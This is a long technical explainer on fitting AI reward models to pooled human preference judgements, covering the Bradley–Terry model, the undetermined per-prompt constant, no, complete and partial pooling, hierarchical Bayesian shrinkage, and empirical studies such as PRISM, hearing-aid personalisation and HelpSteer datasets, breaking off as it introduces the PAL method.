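# Learning reward models from human preference judgements pooled across many tasks

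## What is a reward model, and what does it learn from past judgements?

A reward model is a statistical model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers of AI systems cannot write a formula for a clear explanation or a good poem, but most people can tell which of two responses they prefer, so developers can fit a model to a record of those choices. In this report, a *query* is a prompt together with the two or more responses that a person compares or rates, a *judgement* is the recorded choice or rating, and an *annotator* is the person who gave it.

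In reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original language model. In best-of-n sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, draw n responses to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

Judgements are expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and larger ones can cost far more. Even a big budget buys only a few judgements on any one narrow topic or from any one person. Developers therefore pool past judgements from many topics, people and datasets, and fit one model or several linked models to them.

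The mathematics is much older than its use in AI. Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952 to rank competitors, and by 1973 Springall had extended it to competitors described by measured features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently brought preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to continuous control in 2017, and developers of language models took it up soon afterwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concludes, from results published in 2024, that the implicit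 reward models this produces generally predict preferences less well than explicit ones.

### From a query to a line of data

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built an open dataset of 40,476 samples. The team took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models, from a pool of 17, respond to each. Three to five annotators then independently compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and justified their rating in a sentence or two.

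Suppose four annotators compare two responses and give scores of −2, −2, −1 and +2. The team keeps the three scores that agree most and drops the +2. The remaining scores average −1.67, which rounds to −2, meaning that response 1 is better. If the three closest scores had differed by more than two points, the team would have excluded the sample altogether. If the average rounds to zero, the sample stays in the public dataset but is not used to train the reward model.

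The usual training method simplifies the record further. Developers often collect graded answers and then, as Lambert notes, reduce them to a binary signal. Each training example then contains only the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. "Chosen" means only that the response was preferred to the rejected one, so both could be wrong.

In the invented example, one person in four clearly preferred response 2, but the triple does not record that preference. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the dataset (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect), but they attribute part of that figure to the filtering. The figure describes the cleaned data, so it is a poor guide to how often people disagreed about responses before filtering.

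### From a line of data to a score

The reward model $r(x, y)$ is often a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training it requires a rule that links scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Gaps add up, so if response A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the model predicts that 88% of people prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two. This puts separate comparisons on one scale, but only to the extent that people's choices fit the formula, which makes specific assumptions about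 the noise in those choices.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made, averaged over all triples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the current model scores response 1 two points above response 2, the loss is 0.13 when the recorded judgement favours response 1 and 2.13 when it favours response 2. The correction is also larger in the second case, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is equal in size to one minus the probability the model gave the recorded choice. That is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

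If 100 people answered the same query and 73 of them chose response 1, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, so a well-fitted gap reflects how lopsided the vote was. With a single judgement, the loss for that query, taken alone, keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

In preference datasets for reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With one comparison per response, N responses give only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N unrelated scores from random pairs takes on the order of N log N.

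A reward model computes its score from features of the text, so what it learns from one text can apply to others. For example, what it learns about helpful comments in one program also applies to the next program. Even a reward model for one narrow subject therefore pools judgements across queries. Pooling across subjects and people works the same way, but it is less certain that the same features deserve the same weight.

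### The undetermined constant

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, which limits what the model can learn from comparisons. Suppose the two answers to a cooking question score 2 and 1, and the two answers to a legal question score 0.5 and −1.5. The model predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer in the first case and 88% in the second. Adding 10 to both legal scores makes them 10.5 and 8.5, but the gap is still 2, so the 88% prediction and the loss on every judgement in the dataset don't change.

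The same holds for any function $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Replace $r(x,y)$ by $r(x,y) + C(x)$ and the constant cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1) + C(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + C(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so we can't tell from the scores whether a cooking answer that scores 2 is better than a legal answer that scores 0.5. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change this.

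Adding a constant that depends only on the prompt to the reward is harmless in the two main uses of a reward model. Best-of-n sampling only ranks responses to the same prompt, so the constant doesn't change the ranking. For training, Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions that differ by such a constant lead to the same optimal language model under the usual penalised objective.

The arbitrary constant $C(x)$ causes problems when scores are compared between prompts or between reward models. For instance, a developer who keeps every training example with a score above 1 is selecting partly on that constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum over several reward models is meaningless if each model has a different $C(x)$. They add a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$,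 which pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to collect, uses a similar centring term so that disagreement among its reward estimates does not merely reflect different constants.

Centring gives the models a common convention, but it doesn't show whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another both end up with scores centred on zero. Ratings of single responses do carry this information, and so would comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons on theoretical grounds, arguing that the paired responses tend to differ more in quality and are therefore easier to label correctly. However, it is less clear how an annotator should judge whether a sonnet is better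 than a piece of tax advice.

This matters for pooling because different tasks mostly have different prompts. A developer can merge a million comparisons between poems with a million comparisons between programs and still have no common scale for scoring poems and programs.

### Three meanings of "task"

A task is a group of queries that a researcher assumes share one reward function. Researchers group queries in different ways, and they have too few judgements for different reasons.

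A task is often a subject area. The NVIDIA dataset has 18,638 general samples but only 4,918 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where annotators needed a relevant degree. It also has 8,857 programming samples, for which annotators needed work experience in software engineering. The mix of programming languages follows what chatbot users had asked about, so Python makes up 38.2% of the programming samples (about 3,400) and Bash 1.0% (about 90). Dividing the data into narrower tasks would leave even fewer samples for each.

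In robotics and games, a task is usually an environment with a goal, such as a robot arm that has to open a drawer. The annotator compares two recorded clips of behaviour. A new goal starts with no judgements, and those from earlier goals transfer only in part, since the movement that best opens a drawer is not the one that best closes it. Kaufmann and colleagues list meta-learning, in which a system uses data from earlier tasks to adapt quickly to a new one, among the methods researchers have developed for this problem.

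Learning one person's preferences can also count as a task. More than 6,400 annotators contributed to the NVIDIA dataset, which works out to an average of roughly 19 to 32 judgements each in the samples that survived filtering. An ordinary user who occasionally clicks a thumbs-up provides fewer. Lambert also stresses that preferences drift with experience, so a person's old judgements may no longer describe what that person wants.

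A single judgement on a Bash script belongs to both a subject area and a person, and a developer may want to pool judgements across subject areas but not across people, or the reverse.

### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

An invented example shows the options. Each query compares a program with detailed comments to the same program without them. The reward function has one unknown, the difference in reward between the two styles, and each task is a programming language. People preferred the commented version in 700 of 1,000 judgements on Python, 60 of 100 on SQL and 1 of 4 on Bash. The table gives the estimated share of people who prefer comments.

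| Task | Judgements | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,000 | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| SQL | 100 | 60% | 69% | 61% |
| Bash | 4 | 25% | 69% | 56% |

*No pooling* fits each task using only its own judgements. This works well for Python, but the Bash estimate is based on four answers, so changing one could move it from 25% to 50%.

*Complete pooling* fits one reward function to all 1,104 judgements as if they came from a single task. The estimate is stable, but about nine in ten of the judgements concern Python, so the model applies Python users' preferences to Bash users. If Bash users prefer bare scripts, the pooled model is wrong about them, and more Python data won't correct the error.

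*Partial pooling* gives each task its own estimate but pulls it towards the results from the other tasks. The table uses a crude version that adds ten imaginary judgements to each task, split 69 to 31 like the pooled data. These barely change the estimate for Python, but they outweigh the four real judgements for Bash. The number ten is arbitrary. With a hierarchical prior, we can instead use the differences between tasks to estimate how strong the pull should be.

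The choice of pooling affects a trained system's behaviour as well as the percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap for comments in Bash is −1.1 with no pooling, 0.8 with complete pooling and about 0.3 with partial pooling. A system trained with no pooling would therefore learn to leave comments out, while one trained with complete or partial pooling would learn to include them, and four judgements are too few to determine which is right.

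A single large neural reward model does not fit neatly under one of these labels. It has one set of parameters for all the data, as in complete pooling, but it also takes the prompt as input, so with enough examples it can learn that comments count for more in Python than in Bash. However, a standard reward model has no input that identifies the annotator, and for the NVIDIA dataset the team averaged the annotators' scores before training. Pooling over people is therefore complete, regardless of how much the model pools across subjects.

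### Two kinds of uncertainty

The same example shows two kinds of uncertainty about the next judgement. With four judgements on Bash, the true share of people who like comments could be almost anything. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as judgements accumulate. With 1,000 judgements on Python, if they are independent, the share is known to within about three percentage points, yet the next annotator still has roughly a 30% chance of preferring the bare program. That remaining variation is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data will measure better but not remove. Some of it is disagreement between people, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may differ. A reward gap alone does not distinguish the two kinds, because a gap of zero can mean either that people split evenly on a pair of responses or that the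 model has never had data on anything like them.

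## How does a hierarchical prior pass information from one task to another?

A hierarchical prior replaces the arbitrary ten imaginary judgements in the programming example with a number estimated from how much the tasks differ. If people's taste for comments is similar across fifty other languages, four judgements on Bash should barely move the Bash estimate away from the rest. The more that taste varies between languages, the more weight those four judgements should get.

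### Three levels

Ratings make a simpler starting point than comparisons, because the algebra is exact. Suppose many people rate a chatbot's responses from 0 to 100, and each person counts as a task. The unknown for person $j$ is $\theta_j$, the average rating that this person would give in the long run. The model has three levels:

$$\mu,\ \tau^2 \ \text{(shared by everyone)}, \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad y_{ij} \sim N(\theta_j, \sigma^2)$$

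The top level of the model contains the population mean μ and the between-task variance τ². Each person's long-run average is a draw from that population, and each rating $y_{ij}$ is the person's average plus noise with variance σ².

Ann's ratings shift our estimates of the population parameters μ and τ², and those estimates are the starting point for Ben. Information passes between tasks only through these estimates, so if we knew μ and τ² exactly, Ann's ratings would not change what we infer about Ben.

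In most reward models, $\theta_j$ is a list of weights, one for each feature of a response, and τ² becomes a covariance matrix, so information can also pass between features. Suppose people who like short responses also tend to like blunt ones, and the two weights have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. If the model estimates from someone's judgements on length that their weight for brevity is 10 points above average, it will estimate their weight for bluntness at 6 points above average before they have judged any blunt responses.

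### The estimate for one person

A new person gives $n$ ratings with an average of $\hat\theta$. The sampling variance of that average is $V = \sigma^2/n$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat\theta-\theta)^2}{2V}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the result is another normal distribution. Collecting the terms gives a precision (one divided by the variance) of $1/\tau^2 + 1/V$, and a mean that weights each source of information by its precision:

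$$\frac{\mu/\tau^2 + \hat\theta/V}{1/\tau^2 + 1/V} = \omega\,\hat\theta + (1-\omega)\,\mu, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

The remaining variance is $\omega V$, which is always smaller than both V and τ².

Suppose ratings average 60 across people, τ is 10, and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 20. The new person's ratings average 80.

| Ratings given | V | ω | Estimate | Standard deviation |
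|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.2 | 64 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 70 | 7.1 |
| 36 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 78 | 3.2 |

The weight can also be written as $n/(n + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$. Here σ²/τ² is 4, so the prior counts as much as four imaginary ratings of 60. If people differed less, with a τ of 2, the prior would count as much as 100 ratings, and four real ratings averaging 80 would raise the estimate only to 60.8. With a τ of 40, the prior would count as much as a quarter of a rating, and the estimate would be 78.8. Complete pooling is the extreme where τ is zero, and no pooling is the extreme where τ is infinite.

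The standard deviations in the table measure epistemic uncertainty about the person's long-run average. A prediction of the next single rating is much less precise because it also includes the noise. Its standard deviation is 22.4 with no ratings, 21.2 with four and 20.2 with thirty-six. Even a large improvement in the estimate of a person's average therefore looks small when researchers measure it by the error in predicting single ratings.

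### Who gains from shrinkage

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper that applies this estimate to a reward model's scores, writes the expected squared error across the population as

$$\omega^2 V + (1-\omega)^2\tau^2$$

The first term is the error from noise in the person's own ratings, and the second is the error from pulling people towards an average that doesn't fit them. With four ratings in the example, no pooling (ω = 1) and complete pooling (ω = 0) both have an expected squared error of 100, and shrinkage with ω = 0.5 reduces it to 50. With 36 ratings, the error without pooling is only 11.1, and shrinkage reduces it to 10. The benefit over both alternatives is greatest when V and τ² are about equal.

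An imprecise value of τ² adds little error, because the error curve is flat near its minimum. With four ratings, using 50 or 200 instead of the true value of 100 would raise the error from 50 to 55.6.

These are averages over the population, and some people do worse. For someone whose long-run average is 90, the four-rating estimate averages 75, and its expected squared error is 250, compared with 100 with no pooling. In this example, no pooling would be more accurate for about one person in twelve, those more than 17 points from the population mean. Complete pooling would be more accurate for about 44% of people, those within 6 points of the mean, because the mean already describes them well and their own noisy ratings mostly pull the estimate away from their true average.

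### Estimating how much tasks differ

People's observed averages differ partly because their long-run averages differ and partly because each person has given few ratings. The variance between observed averages is therefore τ² + V, and subtracting V gives an estimate of τ². If averages of four ratings have a variance of 200 across people, and V is 100, then the estimate of τ² is 100. Raj uses this method and sets the estimate to zero if the result is negative.

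The estimate of $\tau^2$ is accurate only with many tasks. When V is the same for all J people, its standard error is $(\tau^2+V)\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$. In the example, where the true value is 100, the standard error is 94 with ten people, 28 with a hundred and 9 with a thousand. With ten people the estimate is zero about one time in eight, and the method then switches to complete pooling even though people differ. Unlimited ratings from each of the same ten people would only reduce the standard error to 47, because ten people are still a small sample of a population.

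Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, distinguish two ways of handling the top level. *Empirical Bayes* picks the best-fitting values of μ and τ² and treats them as known. *Hierarchical Bayes* in the strict sense gives μ and τ² a prior, called a hyperprior, and averages over the values that are plausible given the data. The two methods give nearly the same answer with a thousand tasks, but with ten, empirical Bayes understates the uncertainty because it ignores the possibility that its estimate of τ² is wrong.

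When each task has many parameters, developers often use an iterative method called expectation maximisation. In *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009) treat each person as a task. They start with a guess at the population's mean and covariance and use it to compute each person's posterior distribution. They then set the new population mean to the average of the individual means, and the new covariance to the variance between those means plus the average remaining uncertainty about each person, adjusted slightly by a hyperprior. They repeat the two steps until the values settle.

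Leaving out the remaining uncertainty would make the estimate of τ² too low, because shrunken estimates vary less than people's true values. In the example with four ratings each, the shrunken estimates have a variance of only 50. Adding the remaining uncertainty about each person, which is also 50, gives the correct τ² of 100.

### Exchangeability

The model assumes that tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that before anyone sees the judgements, swapping the labels of any two tasks would leave the joint probability distribution of the tasks' reward parameters unchanged. Exchangeable tasks can still differ greatly if τ² is large, but nothing known in advance should predict which tasks will have high parameter values and which low.

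Developers often know that some tasks are more alike than others. Bash and PowerShell are both used for short system scripts, so the estimate for Bash should probably lean more towards PowerShell than towards Python. The three-level model instead pulls it equally towards all languages. A developer can fix this by giving each group of similar tasks its own prior or by letting μ depend on known features of the task. Birlutiu and colleagues fitted data from people with normal hearing and people with impaired hearing separately for this reason, and they suggest learning such groups from the data.

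Known features do not always help much. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained how people used a rating scale. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and how high people's ratings were overall remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

A new task must also come from the same population as the old ones. The standard deviation of 10 for someone with no ratings is right only if that person resembles a random draw from past annotators. Suppose a developer learns the prior from paid annotators and then applies it to users whose ratings average 40. The model's initial estimate for each user is 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and after four ratings averaging 40 the estimate is still 50.

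The simple formula also assumes that how many ratings a person gives is unrelated to their long-run average. Raj's estimate of the population mean gives more weight to people whose averages are estimated precisely, who are mostly those who rated a lot. If frequent raters are harsher than occasional ones, the model will pull occasional raters towards a mean that is too low for them.

### Choices instead of ratings

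When the data are comparisons, θ becomes a reward gap, and each judgement multiplies the prior by a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The product is no longer a normal distribution, and its mean and variance have no simple formula.

Take a reward gap with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one judgement in favour of response 1. The posterior is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-\theta^2/2}}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

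The *Laplace approximation* finds the peak of this curve and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. It gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.90. Numerical integration gives 0.41 and 0.91, so the approximation is very close here. It becomes less accurate when the prior is wide and all the judgements agree, because the true distribution is then lopsided. Unanimous judgements rule out large negative gaps but not large positive ones.

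*Variational* methods choose the member of a family of simple distributions that is closest to the true posterior by some measure of distance. Expectation propagation, a related method, processes the judgements one at a time and matches the mean and variance after each. *Sampling* draws many values of θ in proportion to their posterior probability, which is accurate with enough draws but slow. *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on a tree-based preference model, lists Laplace, expectation propagation and sampling as the usual options for comparison data. Birlutiu and colleagues argue that a normal approximation is safe with few judgements, because the posterior stays close to the normal prior, and with many, because the posterior approaches a normal distribution.

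The likelihood doesn't have to be logistic. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) also covers models of people who can't tell two similar options apart and people with several conflicting goals.

The approximation also gives a rough value of V for comparisons. If the model predicts a preference with probability p, one comparison adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the reward gap. That is 0.25 when people are evenly split and about 0.10 when 88% agree, so more predictable comparisons carry less information. In Bash, one vote in four favoured comments, which gives an estimated gap of −1.1 with a V of about 1.33. The pooled gap was 0.8. If τ between languages is 0.5, the shrunken Bash gap is about 0.5, and the model predicts that 62% of people prefer comments. If τ is 2, the gap is about −0.6 and the prediction is 35%. The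 sign changes when τ is close to 1, so whether a system trained on these scores would write comments in Bash depends on how much programming languages differ, which cannot be estimated from four Bash judgements alone.

### From consumer panels to hearing aids

Much of this method comes from marketing. In conjoint analysis, market researchers ask consumers to choose between product descriptions, then infer the weight each consumer gives to price, size and other attributes. Each consumer answers only a few questions, so researchers use a shared prior to link the consumers' weights. Birlutiu and colleagues note that their set-up, in which many people answer the same panel of choice questions, is standard in marketing.

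They replaced the fixed list of attributes with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions. Under this prior, the utilities of any set of options are jointly normal, and a kernel function determines how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated, usually based on the options' similarity. To link people, they wrote each person's utility function as a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each option in the dataset, and gave everyone's weights a common normal prior.

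The researchers used data from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing. Each person had compared 576 pairs of sounds processed with different hearing-aid settings. The researchers left out one person at a time, learned the prior from the rest of the group, and then predicted the left-out person's choices from a growing number of that person's judgements. They compared these predictions with those from a flat prior, which contained no information from other people.

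The learned prior helped most when the new person had given few judgements, and the two methods' predictions converged as judgements accumulated, as the formula for ω implies. However, the researchers report accuracy only where the two methods disagreed, so the results don't show how much accuracy improved overall. They also estimated a large covariance matrix from only 13 or 17 people, so they relied heavily on the hyperprior to keep it stable.

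In *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (2012), Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tested this hierarchical model on other data, along with their own model, which takes less computation. Their model treats each person's preference function as a weighted mixture of up to 20 shared functions, so it learns those instead of one function per person. They sampled 100 users from each dataset, gave each method 20 comparisons per user, and repeated the experiment on 25 random splits. The table shows the share of wrong predictions on three of their datasets.

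| Dataset | Separate fit per user | Hierarchical prior | Shared functions | Shared functions plus user features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 18.7% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| Film preferences | 21.7% | 16.8% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 2010 UK election votes | 30.0% | 7.7% | 12.3% | 19.9% |

Both ways of sharing information beat separate fits. Adding user features made the predictions worse, and Houlsby and colleagues conclude that users with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences in these datasets. The shared-function model took about 4 seconds to train on the sushi data, compared with 20 for the model with the hierarchical prior. *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning* (Khan, Ko and Seeger, 2014) later extended similar models to datasets with about 3 million observations.

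Neither the hearing-aid study nor the comparison by Houlsby and colleagues included complete pooling, which fits one model to everyone's judgements. If everyone in a dataset has nearly the same preferences, this simpler model would also beat separate fits. The results therefore show that other people's judgements are useful, but not that partial pooling is the best way to use them.

### Learning from behaviour

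Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf included complete pooling, but only on simulated data. They say their method generalises the first version of the hearing-aid model, published as *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, from choices between options to sequences of actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches an agent act and infers the reward function that would explain its behaviour. A task here can be one expert pursuing a new goal, or a different expert pursuing the same goal in their own way.

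At the top of their model is a hyperprior over populations of reward functions. Each task's reward function is a draw from one such population, and the agent in that task picks better actions with higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(c\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(c\,Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $c$ measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. With two actions and $c = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to actions.

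Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws a population from the hyperprior, draws a reward function for each task from that population, and calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under those rewards. After many repetitions, it averages the reward functions, weighting each draw in proportion to that probability. The weight is a product over all tasks, so with a lot of data almost every draw gets a weight near zero, and they found the method very inefficient. In their larger experiment, they used a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which moves step by step towards more probable values.

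That experiment used randomly generated environments. The researchers drew the reward functions of 20 tasks from a hierarchical model, simulated one 50-step demonstration for each, and averaged the results over 100 runs. A flat version of their method, which assumed one reward function for all demonstrations, found policies that outperformed the demonstrator, but it slowly got worse as tasks were added because each had a different reward function. The hierarchical version did clearly better, and its lead grew with the number of tasks.

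A smaller experiment compared the hierarchical method with imitating the demonstrator, using ten demonstrations divided among one, two, five or ten tasks. The hierarchical method's advantage increased with the number of tasks.

The researchers generated the tasks from a hierarchical model, so the tasks were exchangeable by construction. The experiments show that the method works when tasks are exchangeable, and that complete pooling gets worse as different tasks accumulate. They don't test how well the exchangeability assumption fits real people.

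### A test on 1,394 annotators

PRISM is a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on 26,876 of its comparisons, left the model unchanged from then on, and fitted a straight line for each person to convert its score into that person's ratings:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how widely person $j$ spreads their ratings for a given difference in reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ describes how high their ratings are overall. Raj fitted a line for each of the 1,394 people with at least six ratings, used the formula for ω to shrink each person's slope and offset towards the population mean, and tested the predictions on ratings left out of the fit.

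| Method | Typical error in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score without calibration | 27.13 |
| Complete pooling: one line for everyone | 25.52 |
| No pooling: a separate line per person | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling: separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Partial pooling lowers the root-mean-square error by 2.19 points on the rating scale, or 8.6%, compared with complete pooling. Fitting each person separately accounts for most of that gain (1.79 points), and shrinkage accounts for the other 0.40.

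The variance estimates help explain this. The offsets have a standard deviation of about 10.8 between people, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 23.5, which is close to the worked example. The prior on the offset therefore carries as much weight as about five ratings, and people in the dataset had given between 6 and 144. For many of them, V was already small compared with τ². The noise also limits how far any method could reduce the error.

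Shrinkage matters more when each person has given fewer ratings. When Raj limited the number of ratings per person, shrinkage beat complete pooling from five ratings onwards, while separate lines needed 20 to match complete pooling. At around three ratings, shrinkage was worse than complete pooling. That should not happen on average at any sample size if the model's variances are correct, so the likely cause is that three ratings are too few to estimate a person's line and its sampling variance well. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five ratings.

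The gain also depends on which ratings are held out for testing. It falls to 7.6% when the model is tested on later ratings than those it was fitted to, and to 5.9% when whole conversations are held out. In the second case, a method that groups users around learned prototypes does better, with a gain of 8.1%.

#### Scale use and preference

Raj then tested how much of the gain depends on the reward model. In one ablation he permuted the rewards, so that a response's score was unrelated to the response. Shrinking the offsets still reduced the error, because it only requires knowing that some people give higher ratings than others. With the real rewards, shrinking offsets alone gave a gain of 7.5%, and shrinking slopes alone gave 0.7%. Shrinking slopes as well as offsets added about one percentage point to the gain from offsets alone, and only this part disappeared when the rewards were permuted.

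Most of what the method learns about people is therefore how generously they rate. This helps predict ratings, but it has no effect on comparisons because a person's offset cancels out, as the constant $C(x)$ does.

The slope cannot change which response the model ranks higher either. As long as $\alpha_j$ is positive, a response with a higher reward also gets a higher predicted rating, so the ranking is the same for every person. The model therefore ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without shrinkage. One person's shrunken slope was slightly negative, but this had no measurable effect. If two people want opposite things from a chatbot, this kind of calibration will still predict the same choice for both. Predicting different choices requires partial pooling of the reward function itself, as in the hearing-aid study.

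The slope can still change how confident the model is in a choice. Raj reports that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, while the median change was close to zero. He attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But offsets cancel in the formula, so unusual slopes seem a more likely explanation.

Shrinkage made predictions worse than complete pooling for 392 people, 28% of the total. Under the model, extreme raters should gain from partial pooling, because complete pooling pulls them even further towards the mean. In the worked example, the people whose predictions get worse are close to the average. Raj instead attributes the worse predictions to rare, extreme raters being pulled towards the mean, and he recommends checking the effect on minorities. His concern is reasonable, but the relevant comparison for extreme raters is with separate lines,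 where shrinkage gave a lower error for 77% of people.

#### Where the method did not transfer

The method also reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful responses were. On OASST2, a set of open-source conversations grouped by author, the gain was only 1.2%.

The method did not work consistently across language models in another test. Raj used the HelpSteer2 dataset, which does not identify its annotators, and treated its five rating scales (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as five people. With a reward model trained to predict coherence, the error on coherence fell by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3-medium, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to tell whether the error rose or fell.

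The two failing models gave nearly the same score to every response, and a slope fitted to scores that hardly vary is very unstable. When Raj trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, calibration improved the coherence predictions in every case, so the language models alone do not explain the failure. He does not claim to have found the cause. Five rating scales are too few to learn a population from, and they are not people, so these results are better evidence of how the method depends on the reward model than of how pooling works across annotators.

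Raj derived a formula that uses τ², the noise and the number of ratings per person to predict the gain. On four datasets with finer scales than MultiPref's five-point preference scale, its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. For MultiPref, it predicted a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. The problem there was the normal distribution, which Raj suggests replacing with one that suits answers on a five-point scale.

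### When differences between people are hard to find

Raj had enough ratings per person to measure how people differed, but an earlier project by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organisation Ought did not. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Participants estimated the probability that a statement was true. Some statements were about quantities, such as whether a blue whale is lighter than 50,000 kg, and others were claims by US politicians. Each person answered a question quickly and could then revise the answer twice with more time. The researchers aimed to predict people's slow, careful answers from their quick ones, which take much less time to collect.

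The researchers expected people to differ in skill and areas of knowledge, which would let a model learn about one person from similar people. They ranked participants by accuracy on a random half of the quantity questions, then checked the same people's accuracy on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate. The median participant had answered only five questions, and much of the apparent variation was noise.

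The prediction results were consistent with this. The researchers' hierarchical Bayesian regression pooled everyone's answers to the same question without using information about who gave them. Its mean squared error was 0.098 on the quantity questions and 0.123 on the political ones, the lowest of any method without access to the correct answers. A neural network that learned a representation of each person had errors of 0.136 and 0.130, barely better than the 0.138 and 0.137 from always answering 50%. When the researchers removed most of the slow answers from the training data, the hierarchical regression did as well as or slightly worse than a standard recommendation method that also used people's identities.

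The between-person τ² was small compared with V, so ω was close to zero and ignoring who gave each answer did little harm. People may still have differed. Evans and colleagues recommend collecting far more answers per person, reducing noise with practice questions and clearer wording, and asking for more informative answers than a probability on a true-or-false question. A direct estimate of τ² might also have been more sensitive than comparing groups ranked by accuracy, because its precision depends mainly on the number of people, and 619 people answered the quantity questions.

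The choice of questions probably mattered too. Participants were trying to find correct answers, which leaves less room for lasting differences between people than rating a chatbot's responses by taste does.

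## How do neural reward models adapt to a new person or task from a few judgements?

PEBS uses one reward function for everyone, so it can't predict different choices for different people. A hierarchical prior over all the weights of a neural reward model would let the function vary between people, but it has too many parameters to estimate. If the model describes each response by 4,096 features, the covariance matrix of the weights on those features has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and most datasets with identified annotators cover a few thousand people at most. Researchers therefore use the pooled judgements to reduce how much they must estimate from a new person's own judgements.

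### A few weights per person

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, learn K reward functions from everyone's judgements and give each person their own mixture of them:

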